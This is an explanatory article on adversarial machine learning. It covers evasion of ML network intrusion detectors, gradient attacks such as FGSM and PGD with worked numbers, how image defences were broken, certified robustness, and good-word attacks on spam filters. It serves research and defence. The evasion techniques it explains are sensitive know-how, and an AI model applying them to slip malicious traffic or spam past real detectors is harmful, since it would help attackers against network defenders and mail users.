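# Why adversarial defences built for images often fail in network intrusion detection, and what this means for general claims of robustness

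## What does a network intrusion detector see, and how is it fooled?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors the traffic on a computer network and flags attacks. Many newer systems use machine learning programs trained on a large collection of recorded traffic to classify new traffic as normal or malicious. An attacker can often cause such a program to misclassify an input by deliberately altering it, and researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, a large share of which they designed for images and tested on them. Whether such a defence protects a network detector depends on what input the detector reads and how an attacker can alter that input.

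*Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024) divides detection into two main types. Signature-based detection compares traffic with patterns from earlier attacks. It raises few false alarms but misses attacks that nobody has catalogued. Anomaly-based detection models ordinary behaviour and flags departures from it, which catches some new attacks but raises more false alarms. Machine learning came late to this field. It can be used to model ordinary behaviour or to train a classifier on labelled examples of normal and malicious traffic.

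By 1998, security researchers had described the main tricks that attackers used to evade intrusion detectors. One is re-encoding. A web server treats the text "cgi-bin" and its hexadecimal spelling as the same request, but a rule that searches for the plain text misses the hexadecimal version. Another is fragmentation, in which the attacker splits the malicious content across several small packets so that no single packet matches the rule. Both tricks work because the detector and the target computer interpret the same bytes differently, and the remedy is a detector that decodes and reassembles traffic as the target does. An adversarial example can succeed even when the detector has decoded everything correctly, because the model's learned boundary between normal and malicious traffic is wrong for that input. The two kinds of evasion can overlap, since splitting a message into small packets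 also changes the packet counts and sizes that a learned detector may use.

### From photographs, emails and packets to numbers

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. An 8-bit image stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. An image classifier reads this list and returns a score for each possible label. Changing a number changes the corresponding pixel, and any list of values within the range displays as some picture. An attack program has to keep the values within that range, which it does by clipping them, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

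An email needs more conversion. A simple spam filter has a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 10,000 words and turns each message into 10,000 counts. If "free" occurs three times, its count is 3. The counts don't record the order of the words. Neural language models instead split the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and use a table to convert each token into a list of numbers, called its vector. With both methods, many combinations of numbers correspond to no message, because a word can't occur two and a half times and a point halfway between two token vectors is usually not the vector of any token.

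Network traffic undergoes the most conversion before it reaches the detector. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, a public collection of staged attacks and simulated office traffic, documents the steps. Recording software captures the packets, and a program called CICFlowMeter groups them into flows, each one a conversation between two machines. The direction of the first packet counts as forward. A flow that uses TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, normally ends when one side closes the connection, while a flow that uses the simpler protocol UDP ends after a set period, such as 600 seconds. For each flow, the program writes a row of about 80 statistics, including duration, packet counts, packet sizes, the gaps between packets and the number of packets carrying certain control flags. It calculates many of these separately for each direction.

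Suppose a client sends three packets of 60, 500 and 40 bytes, and a server answers with two of 60 and 1,440 bytes, all over half a second. The row for this flow records 3 forward packets totalling 600 bytes with a mean size of 200 bytes, 2 backward packets totalling 1,500 bytes, and a rate of 10 packets per second, but not the packets' contents.

The model also needs a label for every row in its training data. The Institute staged the attacks itself, using 50 machines against a simulated organisation of 420 computers and 30 servers, so it could label each flow from its attack schedule and the flow's addresses, ports and protocol. *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization* (Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, 2018) describes the predecessor, CICIDS2017, which was built in much the same way. It contains five days of traffic captured in July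 2017, and an automated agent generated the normal traffic by imitating the habits of 25 users. After training, the detector assigns a label to each unlabelled row it receives.

### Feature space and problem space

A model's feature space contains the numbers it takes as input, and the problem space contains the real objects those numbers describe. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) represents the step between the two as a function φ, which maps an object z to a list of n numbers, x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the model give x + δ the label the attacker wants. A problem-space attack has to change z itself, and the model then receives whatever numbers φ produces from the changed object.

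For images, the distinction makes little difference to the attacker. Even when a neural network computes hidden features from the pixels, φ is differentiable, meaning that the attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change those features, and so work back to the picture. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that attackers usually can't work back from features to software in this way, and flow records present the same difficulty. Different captures can produce the same row, and some rows match no capture at all. For example, no capture can contain three forward packets with a mean size of 200 bytes and a total size of 700 bytes. A row with those values breaks a domain constraint, which is a rule that every valid input obeys.

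Finding an object that fits the altered numbers is therefore a separate task, and Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions on it. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the object must still do its job, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive any processing that comes before the model. *Functionality-Preserving Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Classification in Cybersecurity and Intrusion Detection* (McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues, 2022) describes the network version of the last condition. A suitable firewall rejects malformed packets, so a malformed adversarial example never reaches its target. A realisable attack is an adversarial example that corresponds to real traffic and still does what the attacker wants.

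These conditions make attacks harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues altered Android malware automatically, taking minutes per app, and evaded both a well-known classifier and a version of it that other researchers had hardened against such attacks.

### What the attacker can touch and know

In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input so that an already trained model misses it. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the training data, for instance by sending misleading traffic during the weeks from which a detector will learn what is normal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces both to security applications. Researchers had shown by 2004 that spam filters could be evaded, and by 2006 that a system that generated signatures for computer worms could be poisoned, years before work on photographs made adversarial examples famous.

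The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the attacker's reach. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be full confidence scores or only the final label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. On a network, though, the attacker has to send every query as traffic, and a failed attempt may raise an alert. Many realistic cases fall between the two. An attacker may know which statistics a detector uses, for example because it relies on a public tool such as CICFlowMeter, but know nothing about the model that processes them.

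Such an attacker can train a surrogate, or stand-in model, use full knowledge of it to build adversarial examples, and send them to the real target. The method relies on attack transfer, which means that an example that fools one model often fools another. McCarthy and colleagues conclude from this that an attack can succeed without complete knowledge of the target. They also defend assuming complete knowledge in tests, by analogy with cryptography, where designers assume that a well-resourced opponent will eventually learn how the system works.

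Real attackers may need less than either assumption allows. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. For network traffic, NIST cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported evading a deep-learning detector of traffic between malware and its controllers. Researchers did this as a demonstration, and it did not lead to an attack in the wild.

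### The perturbation budget and two gradient attacks

A test of a defence has to limit how far the attacker can change the input, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define this limit, the perturbation budget ε, through a set S of allowed changes. In their experiments, S contains every change that moves no single input value by more than ε, and a picture altered within S is meant to look the same to a person. Flow records are not made for a person to look at, so this reason for the limit does not carry over to them. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that a cap on feature-space change is less relevant to problem-space attacks, where the four conditions above set the limits.

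The simplest way to spend the budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the true label. Its gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

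A made-up detector with two features shows the arithmetic. Let x₁ be the rate of forward packets, scaled so that 1 means 1,000 per second, and x₂ the mean packet size, scaled so that 1 means 1,500 bytes. The model computes a score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5, converts it to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and flags the flow if the probability exceeds one half. A malicious flow with x = (0.60, 0.40) scores 0.70, a probability of 0.67, so the detector flags it. For a malicious flow the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its gradient is (0.67 − 1) × (4, −3), or about (−1.33, 1.00). The signs are −1 and +1, so with ε = 0.15 the attack moves the flow to (0.45, 0.55), where the score is −0.35 and the probability 0.41, and the detector labels it normal. In traffic terms, the attacker has slowed down from 600 to 450 packets per second and padded the average packet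 from 600 to 825 bytes, which may well be feasible. But if the model had a third feature for bytes per second, FGSM would move it by ε in the direction set by its own weight, even though packet rate and packet size already determine its value.

The score fell by ε × (4 + 3) = 1.05. Goodfellow and colleagues use this sum to explain adversarial examples. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, so changes too small to notice add up when n is large. If the weights and ε are of similar size, the attack shifts the score far more for a photograph than for a row of 80 statistics, because the photograph has far more inputs. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM examples at ε = 0.25.

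FGSM takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that its designers aimed for speed and not for the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller length α, recalculates the gradient each time, and pulls the point back whenever it leaves the budget:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The symbol Π stands for the pulling back, or projection. With α = 0.06 the two-feature flow moves like this:

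| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score z | Probability of malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| 3, after projection from (0.42, 0.58) | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.41 |

In a linear model of this kind, PGD ends where FGSM did, because the direction of attack never changes and a single step already reaches the worst case. In a neural network, the gradient changes direction as the point moves, and PGD's repeated steps can follow it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs reached very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark for evaluating defences.

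The experiments behind that conjecture used images, where the projection only has to keep each example within ε and the pixel range. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), the projection also enforces the domain constraints that keep an example valid. A tester who omits these constraints when attacking a flow-based detector can get a high success rate with rows that no traffic could produce.

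### Models with and without gradients

FGSM and PGD both need a gradient, and many detectors have no usable one. A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function, so a small change in the input generally produces a small change in the output. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and applies a series of threshold tests, such as "more than 40 forward packets?". Boosted trees are trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs. In both tree models, the output stays constant until an input crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so FGSM and PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the input.

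Tree models can still be attacked. McCarthy and colleagues count random forests among the models for which adversarial examples are a problem, and an attacker can query a forest or attack it through a neural surrogate. But a forest's score against PGD isn't directly comparable with a neural network's, because the two haven't faced the same attack. The same caution applies when a defence is recommended for flow records after being tested on images, where every change within the budget produces a valid picture. A claim that a defence works should specify the inputs, the changes and the model it was tested on.

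## Which defences hold up for images?

Most researchers consider a defence for images to work if the classifier still labels pictures correctly after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit. The classifier's robust accuracy is the share of altered pictures it labels correctly, and its clean accuracy is the same share for unaltered pictures. Most tests use one of three public collections: MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) or ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

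Robust accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In a static test, researchers build adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and check whether the defended version resists them. In an adaptive attack, they design the examples to get past the defence itself. Many image defences published before 2020 passed static tests but later failed against adaptive attacks, so an early report of success on images is weak evidence that a method works at all.

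### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observe in *Feature Squeezing* that a picture holds far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the surplus. Their method removes some of the detail and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

One squeezer lowers the number of colour levels. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, it multiplies the value by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits, a value of 0.60 becomes 9/15. If an attacker raises it by 8/255, to 0.631, the result is still 9/15, because 0.631 × 15 = 9.47, which rounds to 9. But the same increase moves a value of 0.63 from 9/15 to 10/15, so rounding roughly doubles the attacker's change. Other squeezers smooth the picture. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, often 2 by 2, which removes isolated specks. Non-local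 smoothing averages similar patches from different parts of the picture.

The detector then compares the classifier's predictions before and after squeezing:

score = ‖g(x) − g(x squeezed)‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the score is the sum of the absolute differences between the lists before and after squeezing. It runs from 0 to 2. If a classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 before squeezing, and 0.2 and 0.8 afterwards, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector runs several squeezers, takes the highest score and rejects the picture if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues chose each threshold so that at most 5% of the legitimate pictures used for tuning exceeded it. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 1.14, so the detector would reject the picture in this example.

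Against eleven static attacks, the detector caught on average 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, while wrongly rejecting between 4% and 8% of legitimate pictures. It did much worse against some attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 21% of the examples made with FGSM, a one-step gradient attack.

Xu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, developed by other researchers, that searches for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. With no limit on the size of the change, it beat the MNIST detector 68% of the time. Randomising the cut-off in the rounding step reduced this to 17%, but an attack that allowed for three cut-offs at once raised it to about 47%. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3 per pixel, a common budget for MNIST, the basic adaptive attack succeeded 1% of the time.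 This figure may understate the risk, because an attack that searches within the budget from the start could do better than one whose changes are clipped to fit. Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only on MNIST, and wrote that robustness to adaptive attackers needed further investigation.

### Cleaning the picture with an autoencoder

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed squeezers with a trained autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a simpler internal representation. The autoencoder is trained only on normal pictures. Training minimises the average of ‖x − AE(x)‖², where AE(x) is the autoencoder's copy of the picture x (*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

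MagNet is based on the idea that normal pictures occupy a small, smooth region of the space of all possible pictures, called a manifold, and that adversarial examples usually lie off it. Its detector compares each picture x with the autoencoder's copy, AE(x), and rejects the picture if the two differ too much or if the classifier's probabilities for them do. If the picture is accepted, a second component, the reformer, gives the classifier AE(x) instead of x, which should move a slightly altered picture back towards the manifold.

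Meng and Chen measured over 99% accuracy on MNIST against nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. They also tested an attacker who knew both and could therefore treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network and follow the gradient through it. Every adversarial example built this way fooled MagNet's reformer. Meng and Chen argued that defending against an attacker with full knowledge is hard, and proposed training several autoencoders and picking one at random for each use. This raised accuracy from 0 to 80% against an attacker who couldn't predict which one would be picked.

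Attack transfer weakens this remedy, because examples built on the attacker's own autoencoders may also fool the defender's. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that MagNet fails. MagNet also has trouble with some static attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) describes tests in which MagNet did worse against a static attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes.

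Research on input cleaning continues under the name "purification". *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports robust accuracy generally on a par with the best methods that use no extra training data. The method's developers obtained this result using a standard set of attacks, and the history of MagNet is a reason to wait for outsiders to attack the method before relying on the result.

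### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes how developers train the classifier, without altering the input image. A neural network's last step, the softmax function, converts the raw score for each class into a probability. Dividing the scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before this step makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. T is set back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

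Suppose a two-class network trained at T = 10 gives the right class a lead of 50 points. During training, dividing by 10 reduced that lead to 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. At T = 1, the full lead of 50 gives a probability about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, so it becomes zero and FGSM has no direction to follow.

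The adversarial examples still exist, though, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which score is highest, so the boundary between the classes doesn't move. Meng and Chen list three ways round the defence: use a different loss function, calculate the gradient from the raw scores before the softmax, or attack an ordinary network and transfer the examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner had already broken distillation, the one defence they tested, and shown that it did not significantly increase robustness.

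### Detectors of adversarial examples

Detecting an adversarial example looked easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues group the early proposals by what they measure. Some compare an image's internal representation in the network with those of legitimate images. Others train a second network on many adversarial examples, and still others run several versions of the classifier and look for disagreement.

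Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and broke all ten. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker took no account of them. For the rest, Carlini and Wagner chose a loss function suited to each detector. In outline, such an attack minimises

(how strongly the classifier favours the true label) + c × (how suspicious the detector finds the picture)

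where c sets the balance between the two aims. If the attacker can calculate a gradient for both terms, the ordinary step-by-step search applies. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. The detectors had picked up traces of particular attacks, and an attacker who knows of a trace can avoid leaving it.

Breaking a detector may take little effort. One detector published in 2020 uses weak spots, or honeypots, planted in the classifier to lure attacks into a recognisable pattern. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents an attack on this detector, recorded keystroke by keystroke, that took two and a half hours from the first look at the code.

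### Why so many defences had looked strong

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave a common explanation for many of these failures. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed, without proof, that they were secure against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) counts all seven as circumvented. This proportion is more informative than a collection of hand-picked failures would be, because the nine were the full set of such defences at a leading conference.

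*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains how defences can make gradients useless. A rounding step shatters gradients because its output is flat between jumps. Random changes to the input or the network make the gradients differ from run to run. Feeding the output of one network evaluation into another many times can make the gradients vanish or explode.

An attacker can work around each of these problems. For rounding, the attacker uses the real step to compute the classifier's answer but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, for example by treating the step's output as equal to its input. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For a random defence, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

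After 2018, developers of new defences began to run adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences whose developers had attempted this, and circumvented them all. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each defence needs its own. Researchers also often check defences for five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, but in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that a defence can show none of these signs and still rely on obfuscated gradients.

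### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has withstood this scrutiny better than the methods above. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for a picture, y for its true label, S for the set of allowed changes and L for the loss. The inner part looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer part chooses the weights for which this worst loss is smallest on average over the data, which is what E denotes. In practice the developer takes a batch of pictures, runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on each against the current weights, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results, and repeats. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven passes through the network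 instead of one.

The two-feature detector from the previous section shows both the benefit and the drawback. It gave a malicious flow the score 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.5 = 0.70, a loss of 0.40. The worst change at ε = 0.15 lowered the score to −0.35 and raised the loss to 0.88. If training removed the −0.5 from the formula, the attacked flow would score 0.15 and the detector would flag it. But the detector would also flag every normal flow that used to score between −0.5 and 0.

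Adversarial training doesn't depend on a hidden gradient, since it uses the gradient to find the attacks it trains on. A weak test can still make it look worse than a defence that does depend on one. On MNIST, Xu and colleagues compared a network trained with PGD for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel with an ordinary network that used their rounding filter. Against an attacker that didn't account for the filter, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84% at 0.4, while the filtered network kept 87.60%.

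The drop at 0.4 also shows that the protection depends on the size of the perturbation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Training against small changes to every pixel also does not prepare a model for large changes to a few pixels. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained against small changes fell below 10% under attacks on 20 pixels.

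### How robust are the best image classifiers?

The usual yardstick is CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack. Its ranking, as it stood in April 2026, includes these entries:

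| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Top entry (2024), adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with the MeanSparse add-on | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

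The best image classifier on the list gets about 74% of attacked pictures right, on tiny pictures with ten possible labels. Accuracy under attack has improved greatly since Mądry and colleagues' network, mostly through bigger networks and far more training pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading entry at RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones.

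MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network, set a record under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced its robustness below that of the network it was meant to improve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists it as the most robust model, at 75.28%. Another entry, built on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples transferred from its underlying network. Four published defences near the bottom of the list correctly classify less than 1.5% of attacked images.

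A newer paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026), adds a module to the top-ranked network that assigns each picture to the class whose typical features are closest. It reports that robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. An early version only seemed to work because it hid the gradient, so Wang tested the final version with attacks built on stand-in models. This is better practice than in many earlier papers, but Wang designed both the defence and the tests, so 73.71% remains the better-supported figure.

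The loss of clean accuracy in defended models is easy to miss when a paper doesn't compare them with undefended ones. Bunzel made this comparison for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench list. On average, they had 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy was 7.6 points below that of undefended networks of the same or similar design. The top robust network makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on unattacked images as the best undefended model, which reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

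### Randomised smoothing

A score under attack can fall whenever someone finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing offers certified robustness, a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the answer on a given picture. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds independent random noise to every value in each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability p, no change with a Euclidean length below

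R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and the radius is about 0.58.

The formula assumes the worst case. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, the easiest to attack has a straight boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance d towards that boundary lowers the share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Since the defender can only estimate p from samples, the calculation uses a lower bound on p. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.993, which limits the radius at σ = 0.25 to about 0.62.

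A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58 in the example. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, that radius covers less than 3/255 per value, or less than half of one brightness step for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice, and that the method needs a lot of computation. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p but also makes the pictures harder to classify.

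An attacker can still use changes outside the certified radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the Shadow Attack, designed to break certified defences. A picture can change by more than the certified distance and still look the same to a person, so such an attack can succeed without refuting the proof. Proofs at the full 8/255 budget have also come with lower accuracy on clean images. A small network on the RobustBench list, trained with another certification method, has 32.24% provable robust accuracy and only 44.73% clean accuracy.

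### What the methods assume about pictures

Most of these methods treat every input value alike. Feature squeezing applies one rounding rule to the whole picture, adversarial training usually lets each value change by up to the same ε, and randomised smoothing adds noise with the same σ to every value. MagNet's training error weights all pixels equally. This is reasonable when every value is a brightness from 0 to 255. A row of network data can contain both packet counts and durations, so somebody has to choose how to rescale them, and that choice determines how much the attacker may change each one.

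Squeezing also relies on the arrangement of pixels. A median filter can replace an odd pixel because its neighbours usually show the same surface, and non-local smoothing needs patches that recur within the image. Similarly, MagNet can compress a picture because each pixel can be largely predicted from the others. The columns of a flow record have no spatial order, although an autoencoder could still learn other relations between them.

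Adversarial training keeps the label y fixed for every allowed change in the set S, on the assumption that a slightly altered cat is still a cat. If some allowed changes altered the correct answer, the method would train the model to give wrong answers. Randomised smoothing has the same weakness, because it certifies that the model's answer stays constant, not that it is correct. It also classifies noisy copies of the input, which for images are still images, only grainier.

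Defensive distillation depends the least on properties of images, since it operates on class scores and would run unchanged on any neural network classifier. Its weakness is also not specific to images, because an attacker can recover the gradient from the raw scores, or transfer examples from another model without needing the defended model's gradient.

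## Do spam-filter defences carry over to network traffic?

Spam filters and network detectors face attackers with similar constraints. Spammers profit from getting past the filter, but their advertisements must still tell the reader what to buy, just as an altered attack packet must still carry out the attack. Spam research is therefore a better guide than image research to testing network detectors and, to some extent, to limiting the damage from poisoned training data. But the defence that worked best against altered messages was frequent retraining on labelled mail, and many networks lack the labels to do the same.

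### How innocent words lower a spam score

A naive Bayes filter compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent of each other, which is the "naive" part, and adds up their evidence:

score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Words that are more common in spam raise the score, and words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it.

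Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter blocks any message with a spam probability of at least 0.9. "Cheap" occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and "pills" in 10% and 0.5%, so each word multiplies the odds of spam by 20. "Meeting" occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, "attached" in 2% and 10%, and "Thursday" in 1% and 8%. If the filter ignores absent words, the spammer can do this:

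| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Score | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap, pills | 400 to 1 | 5.99 | 0.998 |
| + meeting | 40 to 1 | 3.69 | 0.976 |
| + attached | 8 to 1 | 2.08 | 0.889 |
| + Thursday | 1 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.500 |

Two added words get the message through, and the offer of cheap pills is still in it.

### Good-word attacks and retraining

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many such words a spammer needs. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and tested them on 10,000 messages from May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights, but uses weights chosen in training to best predict the labels. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail and counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

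Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. Common English words helped, but it took more than 800 of them. Words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam worked far better, and a spammer who could send test messages and see the filter's verdict needed fewer still:

| Spammer's method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
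|---|---|---|
| Informed guess, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it. But attackers who could send test messages fooled it more easily, because it relied heavily on a few words. The word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail supplied 63% of the reduction in spam score that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

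The only effective defence Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. In their test, the attacks cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After they added 5,000 altered messages to the training data, with extra weight, both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the simulated spammer kept using the old word lists and did not adapt to the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that retraining works only if the filter's owner can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

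They were sceptical of two other remedies. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the words in plausible sentences. The filter could also give random wrong answers to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer can send more tests and average the results.

Lowd and Meek's companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, gives efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers by probing them, whether their inputs are continuous or yes-or-no. Flow statistics are mostly continuous, so a linear network detector is in principle exposed to the same kind of probing, although Lowd and Meek demonstrated it on spam.

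### Predicting the spammer's move

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to build the spammer's response into the filter by describing a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their experiments, the spammer earned 20 points for every spam message that got through and lost 1 point for every word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The filter earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for missed spam, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate message.

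The spammer looks for the easiest set of changes that will get a message past the filter. For each message it receives, the adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that this spammer would have turned into that message, and uses the total to judge whether it is spam.

On 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages, with the mildest penalty for false alarms, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages when the spam was unaltered. When the spammer added words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The adversary-aware filter did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, though the ordinary filter missed 408.

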